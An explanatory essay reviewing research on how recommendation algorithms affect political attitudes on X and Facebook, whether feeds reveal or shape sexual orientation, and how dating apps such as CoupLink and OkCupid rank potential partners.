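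In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they gave some people politically balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's views about policy.

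This is good evidence against the idea that one evening of one-sided videos turns a moderate into an extremist. But the participants watched only briefly, on an unfamiliar site where they could not build up subscriptions. If feeds influence people mainly through the accounts they come to follow over weeks, an experiment like this would not detect that influence.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

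The experiments described so far left feelings about the parties unchanged. An experiment on X, published in *Science* in 2025, did change them, by targeting a narrower kind of post. An earlier version of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes a browser extension that reordered people's ranked feeds without X's help. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension then moved these posts up for some people and down for others.

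The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. Those who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

Two points is a small change, and the study could not establish how long it would last. Still, it shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment may not have detected this effect because X's algorithm changed much else in the feed besides hostile posts.

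### How the results fit together

The results of the Meta experiments are consistent with those of the X experiment. The Meta experiments only took things away from people who had used a ranked feed for years, and removing the algorithm for such people on X did not change their opinions either. None of the Meta experiments tested what happens when someone who has only ever had a chronological Facebook feed gets a ranked one, and by 2020 few such people were left to recruit.

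The studies also measured different changes. Some of Nyhan and colleagues' measures recorded whether people moved towards their own party's positions. If a feed pushed everyone slightly to the right, Republicans would move towards their party and Democrats away from theirs, and the two shifts would partly cancel out. The X researchers measured left-right positions directly and asked about current events. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), published by the University of St. Gallen, where one of the X researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may change within weeks, while party identity takes much longer.

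In their Facebook study, Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found effects on political attitudes of between 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations. An effect as large as most of those could therefore have occurred on Facebook without the study detecting it.

Finally, political posts made up about 7 percent of what the typical American saw on Facebook in 2020, but nearly half of what the participants saw on X in 2023. The studies defined political posts differently, but that cannot account for such a large gap. An algorithm has fewer chances to change political opinions when the feed it reorders contains little politics.

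### Whether a tilt needs intent

X's owner, Elon Musk, campaigned for Trump in 2024, so many people suspect that the company tilted its feed on purpose. The experiments measured the feed's effects, not the reasons for them, so they can't settle this. But Musk's politics can't be the whole explanation, because Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing parties in 2020, two years before he bought the company. The X experiment also took place about a year before he endorsed Trump. Changes he made may still have added to the tilt.

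A feed can favour one political side without anyone intending it. Suppose a conservative activist and a liberal activist each write a post, and the same user has a predicted 10 percent chance of liking either one. The predicted chance of a reply is 4 percent for the conservative post and 3 percent for the liberal one. Under the weights X published in August 2026, 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, the conservative post scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 and the liberal post 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. The conservative post ranks higher even though the formula contains nothing about politics, and it would do so even if the extra replies were furious.

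Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, attributes the X results to the algorithm promoting highly engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative in that time and place. He argues that another country's feed might lean the other way. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological one, which fits his explanation but does not rule out that X also promoted conservative posts deliberately.

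The direction of the tilt also varies between platforms. The researchers who audited TikTok had earlier found that YouTube's political recommendations leaned left in the United States. This difference would make sense if the tilt depends on who uses a platform and what they respond to, but would be odd if engagement always favoured the right. The researchers say they cannot tell whether TikTok's lean was intentional, a by-product of the system or both.

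Engagement could also push people apart without favouring either side. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model a platform that ranks news by its popularity:

**popularity = clicks + weight × likes and shares**

In one model of feed ranking, people mostly click on items from their own side and items near the top. They like or share an item only if it is close to what they already believe, and people with extreme views do this more often. When the platform gives likes and shares more weight, extreme items move up the feed and get more clicks because they are higher. Engagement rises, and the news people read becomes more polarised and less accurate.

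Germano and colleagues looked for this pattern after Facebook changed its feed ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions". They used surveys from Italy and the United States to compare people who relied on the internet for political news with people who did not. After the change, the internet group became more likely to hold extreme positions and more hostile to the opposing side, relative to the other group.

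This approach can capture how Facebook's 2018 change affected what publishers and parties wrote. The Meta experiments could not capture such effects, because they changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's posts the same. But nobody assigned people at random to rely on the internet, and other events may have affected the two groups differently. Italy, for example, held a bitterly fought general election in March 2018, weeks after the change. The model also fits poorly with Huszár and colleagues' finding that Twitter amplified moderate parties more than extreme ones.

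### Votes

None of these experiments shows that a ranking algorithm changed how anyone voted. Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs in a year without a presidential election, and it did not change which party people supported. In the Meta experiment, chronological feeds did not change turnout.

The closest evidence on vote choice comes from a more drastic experiment, also part of the Meta partnership. It involved 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram. Researchers paid some of them, chosen at random, to deactivate their accounts during the last six weeks before the 2020 election. Gauthier and colleagues report that deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The experiment could not isolate the effect of ranking anyway, because people who leave a platform also lose its advertisements,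 groups and messages from friends.

Effects on votes would be hard to detect even if they existed. If a feed raised support for a candidate from 50 to 50.5 percent, which could decide a close election, an experiment that simply compared two groups would need about 157,000 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Researchers need fewer people if they know how participants voted last time, but few studies outside the companies are close to that size.

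Multiplying the 4.7-point effect on X by the number of users also would not give an estimate of votes. The effect applies to people who had chosen a chronological feed and then switched to the ranked one. Most users already had the ranked feed, so if it changed their opinions, it did so before the experiment began. The participants whose priorities changed might have voted Republican anyway, since the shift seems to have been concentrated among Republicans and independents.

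Ibrahim and colleagues' audit of TikTok leaves open whether the app changes political opinions. They point out that young voters moved ten points towards Trump between 2020 and 2024, and that many of them get their news from TikTok. But young people also faced high rents and prices in those years, which could also explain the shift. The audit used automated accounts, so it could not measure changes in people's opinions or votes.

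## Whether feeds reveal or shape sexual orientation

Some people say that TikTok knew they were gay or bisexual before they did, or even that it made them so. In 2021 the singer Sarah Barrios posted a short song about coming out as bisexual that ends with the words "TikTok made me gay". According to Heggestad's essay on such stories, *Coming Out through Algorithms*, most of the about 5,000 comments agreed with her, but some people objected that this isn't how it works.

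Whether it works like that depends on what Barrios meant. *Prevalence of Sexual and Gender Minorities in a Swedish Adolescent Community Population* (Claesdotter-Knutsson, Kapetanovic and colleagues, 2025) divides sexual orientation into three parts: whom someone is attracted to, what they do, and what they call themselves. Telling other people is a further step. A woman may feel attracted to women from her teens, start calling herself bisexual at thirty, tell her husband a year later and never have a relationship with a woman. A feed could affect any one of these without affecting the others.

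Barrios also sings that she always knew she wasn't straight. *Clocked by the App*, a master's thesis by Argyle (2024), discusses a similar claim about TikTok by the YouTuber Alayna Joy, who had thought of herself as bisexual before she realised she was a lesbian and called off her engagement to a man. TikTok seems to have changed what the two women called themselves, or what they were willing to say in public, but neither describes it creating an attraction to women from nothing.

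### How a system can group people without a label for them

The journalist Ellie House gave one of the best-known accounts, which PinkNews reported in *Netflix, Spotify and TikTok 'knew journalist was bisexual before she did'* (2023). House realised she was bisexual in her second year at university, having previously had one long-term boyfriend and considered herself straight. For several months before that, Netflix had recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, Spotify had suggested "sapphic" playlists, and TikTok had shown her videos by bisexual creators. She says she had never searched for such material, and that Netflix had not recommended the same series to friends with similar backgrounds and viewing histories.

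House asked eight large platforms for the data they held about her. Netflix sent a spreadsheet of every programme and trailer she had watched, showing whether she had selected each one or it had played automatically. Instagram had listed more than 300 topics as her likely interests. She found no sign that any of the platforms had tagged her sexuality, and Spotify told the BBC that its algorithms do not predict sexual orientation from what people listen to.

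All of this can be true even if the recommendations closely follow sexual orientation. Suppose 3 percent of women on a video app watch clips of lesbian couples to the end, but 30 percent of those who like a certain folk singer and a certain football team do. When a new user finishes clips of the singer and the team, the system will predict a fairly high chance that she will finish the couples' clips too. The system uses overlaps in what people watch, much as X does when it matches users with posts, and nobody has to define or record the group.

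Brown gives a parallel example involving race. In 2018, Black Netflix users noticed that the films it suggested often had several Black characters. He considers this pattern an unintended result of predicting what people would watch. A system may also find groups that people have no name for, such as users who recently bought a novelty sweater.

House's data request therefore could not show whether Netflix had in effect detected her orientation. Her viewing may have resembled that of other bisexual women. Or Netflix may have offered many people *You Me Her*, a comedy about a married couple who bring a third person into their relationship, and then recommended similar series to House because she watched it.

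### How often such a guess would be wrong

A system can be good at detecting a small group and still be wrong about most of the people it picks out. Suppose 8 percent of an app's users are gay or bisexual. A system correctly flags 80 percent of them, and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. Among 10,000 users:

- 800 are gay or bisexual, and the system flags 640 of them.
- 9,200 are not, and the system flags 920 of them.

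**share of flagged users who belong to the group = 640 / (640 + 920) = 41%**

The system makes more wrong flags than right ones because 92 percent of users are not gay or bisexual. A flag still raises the probability that a user is gay or bisexual from 8 to 41 percent. For users without a flag, the probability is about 2 percent.

The answer also depends on how the group is defined. Claesdotter-Knutsson and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian adolescents in which 16 percent reported same-sex attraction, 8 percent had had sexual contact with someone of their own sex, and 3 percent identified as gay, lesbian or bisexual. The table applies the same error rates to groups of those sizes, although a real system would probably detect some groups better than others.

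| What defines the group | Share of users | Correct flags per 10,000 | Wrong flags per 10,000 | Flagged users who belong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 16% | 1,280 | 840 | 60% |
| Behaviour | 8% | 640 | 920 | 41% |
| Label | 3% | 240 | 970 | 20% |

A company has no commercial reason to hold back a recommendation until a user's orientation is certain. Suppose a video by a lesbian creator holds the 41 percent of flagged users who belong to the group for 60 seconds on average, and the rest for 5. The overall average is about 28 seconds, so a system that ranks by viewing time would choose this video over one that holds everyone for 20, even though most of the people who see it aren't in the group. Someone who concludes from such a video that the app has identified her as gay is inferring more than the system calculated.

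### Why people remember the correct guesses

The most striking stories come from people whose feeds seemed to reflect their orientation before they had recognised it themselves. Suppose 40 of the 800 gay or bisexual users in the example have not yet realised that they are. The system flags 32 of them. At the same rate, an app with 100 million users would flag 320,000 such people, who could later say that the algorithm had identified their orientation before they did.

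The same app would wrongly flag 9.2 million people, but most would have no reason to remember it. A straight man who gets a few videos about gay dating will probably scroll past them. The system would also miss 80,000 people who have yet to realise that they are gay or bisexual, so they will have no story about an app to tell when they do.

Coming out also changes how people interpret their past. A woman who has just realised that she is bisexual may look back at months of recommendations and notice the queer creators among the cooking and football clips. She would have had little reason to notice them if she still thought she was straight. It was natural for House to ask what signs the platforms had detected in her, but she could ask this only after she knew her orientation.

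### What interviews show

Researchers have mostly studied these experiences by interviewing LGBTQ+ people. For a thesis, Argyle interviewed five TikTok users in Canada who had each discovered some part of a queer identity on the app. One said it was "refreshing to be understood, even if it's by a big bad computer". Argyle thinks it is more accurate to say that TikTok guessed than that it knew. Argyle also warns that anti-gay campaigners could use the phrase "made me gay" to argue that people can be made straight again.

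Justin Ellis and colleagues interviewed 20 LGBTQ+ adults aged 18 to 60 in two Australian cities. Several said the algorithm had known they were queer before they did, according to the University of Newcastle's *'Outed' by the algorithm*. Some found this validating, while others found it confronting or frightening. The researchers coined the term "algorithmic outing" for a platform inferring someone's LGBTQ+ identity and revealing it through recommendations. The term covers both prompting a private realisation and exposing someone to others, which can have very different consequences.

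Feeds also influence what people think being gay looks like. Simpson and Semaan (2021), in *For You, or For "You"?*, interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ TikTok users and found that the app's main feed both affirmed and violated their identities. In a later paper by the same researchers and a colleague, also based on 16 interviews, one Black student found plenty of gay videos but almost none by Black creators, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *CMCI researchers dive into 'dual experience' of LGBTQ users on TikTok*. Other participants felt they had to watch their own behaviour constantly, because one stray click might change everything they saw.

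Karizat and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic folk theories and identity*, interviewed 15 American TikTok users about how they thought the system worked. The interviewees believed it suppressed content related to marginalised groups, including LGBTQ people, whereas some other users think TikTok seeks out gay people. Such beliefs are good evidence of how people make sense of their feeds, but they do not show how the algorithm works.

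Sometimes a feed shows queer content because the user follows queer accounts. In *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing*, Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026) asked 27 British teenagers for screenshots of their recommendations. One 16-year-old said she followed a lot of queer accounts, so she tended to see a lot of LGBTQ content.

These interviews cannot establish that a feed detected or changed anyone's orientation. Participants described the past from memory, could not know what would have happened without the app, and could not see what the system had predicted about them. Argyle also chose participants because they had discovered something about themselves on TikTok, so their stories can't show how often this happens. Interviews are much better at showing what such an experience is like and what people fear from it.

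The stories became common in 2020, when TikTok gained a huge number of users and many people were at home during the pandemic. Someone who came out that year may have done so because of the videos, or because she had months away from school or work to think about herself.

*S'imaginer queer TikTok* (Arseneault, 2025), a thesis from Quebec, combined 11 interviews with a test account, which was used to record how TikTok's recommendations changed as the account developed into that of a queer user. The record from the test account doesn't depend on anyone's memory of what the app showed. But the researcher already knew what kind of user the account was meant to represent, so it couldn't test whether TikTok would detect a sexual orientation that the user wasn't aware of.

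### Who deserves the credit

Heggestad thinks that stories about TikTok making people gay overstate what the algorithm does. In one essay he discusses, the writer says that TikTok knows people better than they know themselves, but she also describes watching and interacting with videos, which is how it learned what to show her. A system recommends queer videos because it predicts that a user will watch them. The user then decides that the algorithm thinks she is gay, and that this fits her. Heggestad argues that she makes this interpretation herself, and that people overlook this when they describe the algorithm as magical.

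He accepts that TikTok affects people, but he thinks users, software and the wider culture all help produce the meaning someone finds in a feed. He hopes a fuller account of these influences will weaken the conservative accusation that social media "grooms" young people into being gay, a claim that treats orientation as the result of a single influence.

This is a useful correction, but Heggestad may overstate how much control users have. He points out that they can reject recommendations, reset the app or delete it. But a feed adapts mainly to how long users watch, and much of that watching is barely deliberate. House decided for herself what to make of the series Netflix offered her, but she gave Netflix a signal about her sexuality without meaning to.

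### Whether a feed can change attraction

Scientists have not settled what causes sexual orientation. *Perceived Biological Bases of Sexual Orientation and Sexual Prejudice* reports that the evidence generally favours biological influences, such as genes and hormones, over social ones. However, *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation*, a paper on revising the International Classification of Diseases, describes the causes as unknown but probably a mixture of genetics, prenatal hormones, life experience and social context.

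*Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sexual Orientation* reports that researchers have found no support for older theories that gay people "recruit" others, or that children learn to be gay from gay parents or relatives. Those theories concerned families and acquaintances, so this evidence does not directly test the effect of feeds. Still, short videos seem unlikely to make someone gay if growing up with a gay parent does not.

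Attraction can change over time, especially among young people. In *How do substance and polysubstance use trajectories differ by sexual attraction*, a study of young people in Switzerland, the share with some same-sex attraction or another minority pattern rose from 11.3 percent at age 17 to 23.4 percent at 24. Claesdotter-Knutsson and colleagues analysed answers from 1,513 Swedish adolescents, some of whom responded at ages 14, 15 and 17. Of those attracted only to their own sex at 15, 17.6 percent of girls and 29.4 percent of boys reported the same pattern at 17, although these percentages may be based on very few people.

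These results don't show that feeds caused the changes. Neither set compares people who saw different recommendations, and people may report new attractions because they have matured or become more willing to admit them. The Swedish participants were 12 or 13 in 2013 and had turned 17 by about 2018, when TikTok was only beginning to spread outside China. Its feed therefore contributed little to the changes in their attractions, though many of them probably used YouTube or Instagram.

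US polling shows a similar timing problem. The share of Americans who described themselves as completely heterosexual fell from 78 percent in 2015 to 69 percent in 2018, before stories about TikTok became common. Morandini, Dacosta and Dar-Nimrod (2021) report these figures in *Exposure to continuous or fluid theories of sexual orientation leads some heterosexuals* and attribute part of the change to greater acceptance. They also wonder whether new ideas about sexuality led some people to recognise attractions they already had.

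To test this, they ran experiments with written articles instead of feeds. In the larger one, 460 Australians who identified as straight each read a short text. One group read that sexual orientation is a continuum with endless gradations, another that it can shift during a lifetime, and a comparison group read about the anatomy of trees. Participants then rated themselves on a nine-point scale from exclusively heterosexual to exclusively homosexual, and answered other questions:

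| Article | Not exclusively heterosexual | Some uncertainty about orientation | Some willingness to have a same-sex experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 7.8% | 19.6% | 29.4% |
| Orientation is a continuum | 36.0% | 41.6% | 48.3% |
| Orientation can shift | 20.7% | 34.8% | 34.8% |

All the differences between the continuum group and the comparison group were statistically significant. The group that read about shifts differed significantly from the comparison group only in the first column. Two other groups read that orientation falls into separate categories or stays fixed, and their self-ratings did not differ significantly from the comparison group's.

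The article probably changed how people described themselves rather than whom they were attracted to, since attraction is unlikely to change in a few minutes. Of the 32 people in the continuum group who did not rate themselves exclusively heterosexual, 21 chose the next point on the scale. Participants may also have guessed which answer was expected, since the researchers told them that orientation was a continuum and then asked them to place themselves on one. In an earlier experiment with 180 students, a similar article did not increase willingness to have same-sex experiences.

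TikTok spreads ideas of this kind. Argyle describes the "Lesbian Masterdoc", an online document that helps women distinguish real attraction to men from social pressure to feel it. Videos about it went viral on TikTok in 2021, and one essayist credits them with helping her realise that she was a lesbian. If one article can change how people rate themselves, months of such videos could plausibly do more. But Morandini and colleagues measured the article's effect immediately after people read it, so we don't know whether it would last.

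The evidence therefore makes it much more plausible that feeds influence how people label their orientation and whether they disclose it than that feeds create attractions. Claesdotter-Knutsson and colleagues cite research finding that people's labels and behaviour change more readily than their attractions. Testing whether feeds create attractions would require randomly assigning people to feeds with more or less queer content, then measuring their attractions separately from their labels over months or years.

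### A separate question about gender identity

Evidence about sexual orientation can't settle whether feeds influence gender identity, a person's sense of being male, female or something else. Arseneault notes that some commentators have warned of a "trans contagion" among young people on TikTok. Others think videos about gender identity help people find words for feelings they already had.

More young people now identify as transgender in surveys, and Swedish diagnoses of gender dysphoria rose significantly between 2005 and 2017. Claesdotter-Knutsson and colleagues call the increase in diagnoses among children puzzling. They cite researchers who found a rise in an American school survey and speculated that lower stigma, greater media presence and more open discussion might explain it. These explanations fit either view, because media attention could mislead some people about themselves and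 help others to understand themselves. Much of the Swedish increase came before TikTok, but that doesn't rule out an influence from other social media.

### Whether to listen to a feed about oneself

A feed that is often wrong about people can still prompt a useful question. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. His attraction to men has become a minor part of his life, and some of his friends don't know about it. He notices that many posts in his feed are aimed at LGBTQ+ people and concludes that he behaves like one of them. He starts to want to explore his bisexuality and be more open about it.

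Brown thinks Hao has learned something valuable. People learn about themselves from parents and friends as well as by introspection, and a feed can draw on behaviour that friends never see. He treats House as a real case of this. However, her account shows only that the recommendations came before her realisation, and she might have come to it just as soon without them.

In *Listening to algorithms*, Doyle (2024) objects to letting software settle questions about one's own mind. As Brown explains, one of Doyle's examples is Amazon's Halo, a wristband that estimated its wearer's emotions from their tone of voice. It would be odd for someone to announce, on the wristband's evidence, that they were angry. The wristband generalises from other people, and Doyle compares this to a court treating a defendant as guilty because he belongs to a group with a high crime rate. In both cases, people feel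 entitled to be treated as exceptions.

Doyle's explanation relies on agentialism, the view that people have authority over their own minds because it is up to them what they believe, want and intend. Someone who asks herself whether she intends to leave her job has to make a decision, and she cannot make it by consulting statistics about similar people. On this view, a person who simply accepts an algorithm's answer to such a question gives up a decision that only she can make.

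Brown replies that Hao and House used recommendations to raise questions, such as whether to explore their bisexuality, and then answered these themselves. Doyle's argument applies only to people who accept the algorithm's output without question. Brown adds that evidence about similar people can be a sensible guide to personal decisions. For example, someone considering having a child may reasonably want to know how people like them have found parenthood.

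Doyle's objection also seems stronger for some parts of sexual orientation than for others. Hao can decide what to call himself and whom to tell, but he can't decide to be attracted to men. If people discover their attractions, outside evidence might help them do so, though most people have better evidence than a feed, such as whom they have had crushes on.

Brown accepts that Hao may have misunderstood his feed, as Farah did in Brown's other example. The system may have chosen the posts only because Hao lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents. Such a mistake would matter little to Hao, who already knew he was bisexual, but it could mislead someone who had no other reason to question their orientation. Brown therefore wants users to be told why posts appear in their feeds. Telling Hao that "users like you" enjoyed a post would be useless unless he knew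 whether "like you" referred to what he watched or where he lived.

He also worries that giving people more control over their feeds could prevent discoveries, since House would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist. He suggests that a platform could tell a user that she often engages with content popular in the LGBTQ+ community and ask whether she wants more. That might help Hao, but if someone else saw the message on his phone, it would be riskier than the videos.

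### When other people can see the screen

Ellis's participants feared exposure when they were online around other people, in places such as buses, cafés and workplaces, which the researchers call hybrid spaces. Algorithms do not account for the risk that someone nearby will see the screen. Participants responded by using privacy settings, keeping several accounts or browsing without posting. The Advocate's *The first one to know you're gay?* describes a 25-year-old lesbian who explored her identity through a profile without her name. This protected her from other users, but the app could still learn from what she watched.

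Exposure is far more dangerous where being gay is punished. Many countries still criminalise same-sex acts, and *Digiqueer criminology and the new LGBTQ+ visibility* (Ellis, 2025) describes renewed censure and criminalisation in many jurisdictions. In such places, a relative, employer or police officer who opens someone's feed may treat the videos as evidence that the person is gay. A viewing history like the one Netflix sent House could reveal the same pattern, even if the company has never recorded anyone's orientation.

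Someone who takes a feed as proof that a user is gay or bisexual could easily be wrong, but may punish the user anyway. In the example with 8 percent of users, 59 percent of those flagged were not gay or bisexual. Yet hiding queer videos from everyone in these countries would also do harm, because an anonymous feed may be one of the few places where a gay teenager can find others like herself.

Ellis's participants suggested clearer consent, privacy protections built into the design and a way to leave sensitive content quickly. A quick exit would help if a colleague sat down next to the user on a bus, but it would do little if the police had already unlocked her phone, unless the app had also stopped keeping a record of what she watched.

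## How ranking affects dating and pornography choices

Dating apps usually ask new users whom they want to meet, so they have less need to infer anyone's orientation. Their ranking affects which of the thousands of possible partners a user sees.

### Why ranking people is harder than ranking posts

Dating services recommend people to each other, which researchers call reciprocal recommendation. Unlike a video, a recommended person can turn down the user. According to *Beyond Personalization* (2019), the first system to use reciprocity in online dating was RECON, which gave each pair a compatibility score based on both people's preferences.

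Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, describe how this works at CoupLink, a Japanese dating service. Each day it offers users a fixed number of profiles, one at a time, to like or skip. Men send most of the first likes. If the woman likes the man back, the two have matched and can exchange messages. CoupLink estimates the chance of this by multiplying four predictions:

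**chance of a match = he logs in × he likes her × she logs in × she likes him back**

Suppose a man using a dating app has a 60 percent chance of liking Aiko and a 30 percent chance of liking Yui. Aiko has a 50 percent chance of logging in and a 5 percent chance of liking him back, while Yui's chances are 80 and 40 percent. He then has a 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.5 percent chance of matching with Aiko and a 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 9.6 percent chance of matching with Yui. If the app ranks by likes, it will show him Aiko first, and if it ranks by matches, it will show him Yui first.

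Attention is also scarcer than on a video site. A popular video can take another million viewers, but a popular woman can't hold a thousand conversations. Sekiya and colleagues therefore discount matches with women who have many of them. They assume that each woman picks one of the day's matches at random to pursue, so if she expects *m* matches, each counts as:

**(1 − e^(−m)) / m**

A match with a woman who expects one match a day counts as 0.63, and a match with a woman who expects five counts as 0.20. The researchers call the discounted total "effective" matches. They simulated several rankings using CoupLink's own predictions for about 8,000 men and 5,000 women in the region around Tokyo:

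| Ranking | Average likes | Average matches | Effective matches | Woman's chance of any match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By predicted likes | 5.38 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 3.4% |
| By predicted matches | 3.69 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 8.6% |
| By predicted matches, with a cap | 3.66 | 0.093 | 0.062 | 9.3% |

Ranking by matches produced 31 percent fewer likes than ranking by likes, but three times as many matches. A company that judged its app by likes would have chosen the ranking that introduced the fewest people. The cap in the last row stopped recommending a woman once her expected matches reached 1.5 a day. It affected only the most sought-after women, and it spread matches over more people but lowered the total.

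CoupLink tried the cap around Tokyo for two weeks in January 2026 and kept its usual system in two other regions. Women around Tokyo received more likes, but neither matches nor effective matches changed significantly, and messages fell slightly. When the researchers left out the top 0.1 percent of women's daily records, effective matches and the chance of a match rose. They argue that these few women drew many likes that rarely led to conversations. But this excludes the women who lost most from the cap, and comparing so few regions can't rule out other local causes.

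### What a dating service gains from a match

A customer who finds a lasting partner may cancel their dating app subscription. This makes people suspect that apps hold back good matches to keep customers paying.

Dating platforms seem to hurt their business in the short run if they hold back matches. Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues found in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) that users of a large dating platform were more likely to leave within a month if they had few matches, and that the first few matches made the most difference. The researchers designed a ranking that estimates how much each possible recommendation would raise the chance of both people staying. For example, if one more match would raise a newcomer's chance of staying from 60 to 75 percent, and a popular user's from 95 to 95.2 percent, the system will recommend the newcomer, other things being equal. In tests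 on synthetic data and data from a Japanese dating platform, this ranking kept more users than rankings designed to maximise matches or fairness.

However, people who are keen on online dating may both get more matches and stay longer, so the matches may not be why they stay. A match here only means that two users liked each other. When the goal is to keep users, a couple who fall in love and delete the app count as two lost users.

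*Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (2025), an economic model, gives some reason to doubt that profit requires delaying matches. Under certain conditions, the model's profit-maximising platform introduces people only to suitable partners, every meeting leads to a match, and nobody stays single longer than is efficient. But this result comes from the model's main version, which assumes that payments don't depend on staying single, whereas payments for most dating subscriptions do.

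Who a dating app shows its users depends on what its ranking is meant to maximise. Ranking by likes favours people whom others find attractive, even if they never reply. Ranking by matches favours people who log in often and like others back, while ranking by retention favours those who might otherwise give up. Ranking by lasting relationships would be much harder, because couples soon move their conversations off the app.

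### Popularity and race

*Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, by Celdir, Cho and Hwang, reports a study of more than 240,000 users of an Asian dating platform over three months (described in Carnegie Mellon University's *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps*, 2023). The higher other users rated someone's attractiveness, the more often the algorithm recommended them. The paper explains that individual tastes are hard to discover, so platforms fall back on recommending people whom almost everyone likes.

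The researchers also modelled a platform that gave everyone an equal chance of being recommended. This lowered revenue and tended to produce fewer matches, because popular users prompt more likes and messages, and many of them match with less popular people. Showing popular users more often stops helping if they become so selective that less popular people cannot match with them. Sekiya and colleagues' simulation fits this, since their cap worked best when it was loose. Both results suggest that limiting extreme popularity does more good than equal exposure.

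None of these studies measured race, but ranking could strengthen a racial preference as well as reflect it. Suppose an app shows a man equal numbers of Black and white women, and he likes 16 percent of the Black women and 20 percent of the white women, so about 44 percent of his likes go to Black women. If the app knows nothing else that distinguishes the profiles, and shows him only those he is most likely to like, he will see only white women. All his likes will then go to white women, and the app will collect no evidence that he also likes Black women.

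Requiring both people to like each other can widen the racial gap in matches. If two people are each 20 percent less likely to like someone of the other's race, their chance of a match falls by 36 percent, because the two probabilities are multiplied. Researchers could measure how much a real app strengthens such preferences by comparing whom users like in its ranked selection with whom they like in a random one.

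### OkCupid's false match scores

An app's claim that two people suit each other may itself change how they behave. The dating site OkCupid tested this by giving some users false information. The site calculates a match percentage for each pair from their answers to questions. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, OkCupid co-founder Rudder (2014) wrote that this percentage predicted conversations well, but that the company worried it might work only because people believed it.

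OkCupid first told pairs with a match score of 30 percent that their score was 90 percent. They sent more first messages, as Rudder expected, because the site had taught them to trust the score. The company then checked whether a first message led to an exchange of four messages, its threshold for a real conversation.

To check whether real compatibility mattered at all, OkCupid took pairs with scores of 30, 60 and 90 percent and showed each pair one of these three numbers at random. The displayed score was therefore wrong two-thirds of the time, as The Society Pages (2014) noted. Live Science's *Like Facebook, OKCupid Experimented with Users* reported how often the pairs at the two extremes went on to have a conversation:

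| Real score | Told 30% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Changing the displayed score from 30 to 90 percent added 7 percentage points for badly matched pairs and 4 for well-matched ones. The same difference in real compatibility added 6 points when the site displayed 30 percent and 3 when it displayed 90. The displayed score therefore mattered at least as much as real compatibility. Pairs did best when both were high.

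Rudder concluded that the suggestion caused people to like each other. A reader named Jennifer objected in the comments that exchanging four messages may show only that people gave each other a chance because they trusted the site. She had stayed on boring dates with matches above 90 percent, hoping they would improve. OkCupid saw a similar but noisier pattern in exchanges of contact details. Those are a slightly stronger sign of interest than messages, but they still don't show that anyone formed a relationship.

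The comparison may understate the effect of the false score. High scores prompted more people to write in the first place, and the extra messages may have come from people who were less interested.

The experiment became public a month after Facebook caused an uproar by revealing it had changed the emotional mix of posts in almost 700,000 users' feeds. *Why OKCupid sending users on bad dates was a good idea* (Dalton, 2014) reports that many OkCupid users were outraged and felt they had been "treated like lab rats". One wrote under Rudder's post that they had turned down lots of men because of the match percentages. Another, who had run psychology experiments, accepted tests of page designs but said this one was "just lying to people" and called for independent review. Other readers liked the company's willingness to test itself.

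Rudder wrote that every website experiments on its users, and in a radio interview he defended doing so without their permission (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014, *It's Not OK Cupid*). OkCupid told the users their correct scores afterwards. Whether the false scores manipulated them depends on how manipulation is defined, which the next section discusses.

### Looks and body standards

OkCupid also found that the design of a site can change how much looks matter. On 15 January 2013 it removed all photos for seven hours. Activity fell sharply, but the people who stayed replied to first messages 44 percent more often than on a normal day, though they may have cared less about looks than those who left. When the photos returned, 2,200 people were in conversations that had begun without photos, and those conversations tapered off.

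*A Longitudinal Study on the Attitudes of Gay Men in Beijing* (Meng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) followed 17 men who used gay dating and social apps such as Blued and Aloha, with interviews in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. Thirteen men remained in 2023. The men's overall rating of the apps rose from 6.5 out of 10 in 2014 to 8.2 in 2017, then fell to 3.5 in 2023. Their rating of how clean and usable the apps were rose from 6.3 in 2014 to 9.1 in 2023.

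Nine of the 15 men interviewed in 2020 had experienced discrimination over their appearance or felt under pressure about it. One had put on weight, and when he posted a photo he got at least twenty comments calling him a pig. Another said that conversations ended as soon as he sent his picture. Four of the other six thought such discrimination was reasonable or admitted discriminating this way themselves.

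Meng and colleagues partly blame recommendation algorithms for users' increased anxiety about their bodies, arguing that systems designed to raise short-term engagement and match rates promote certain body types. They suggest letting users give less weight to popular photos and more to shared interests.

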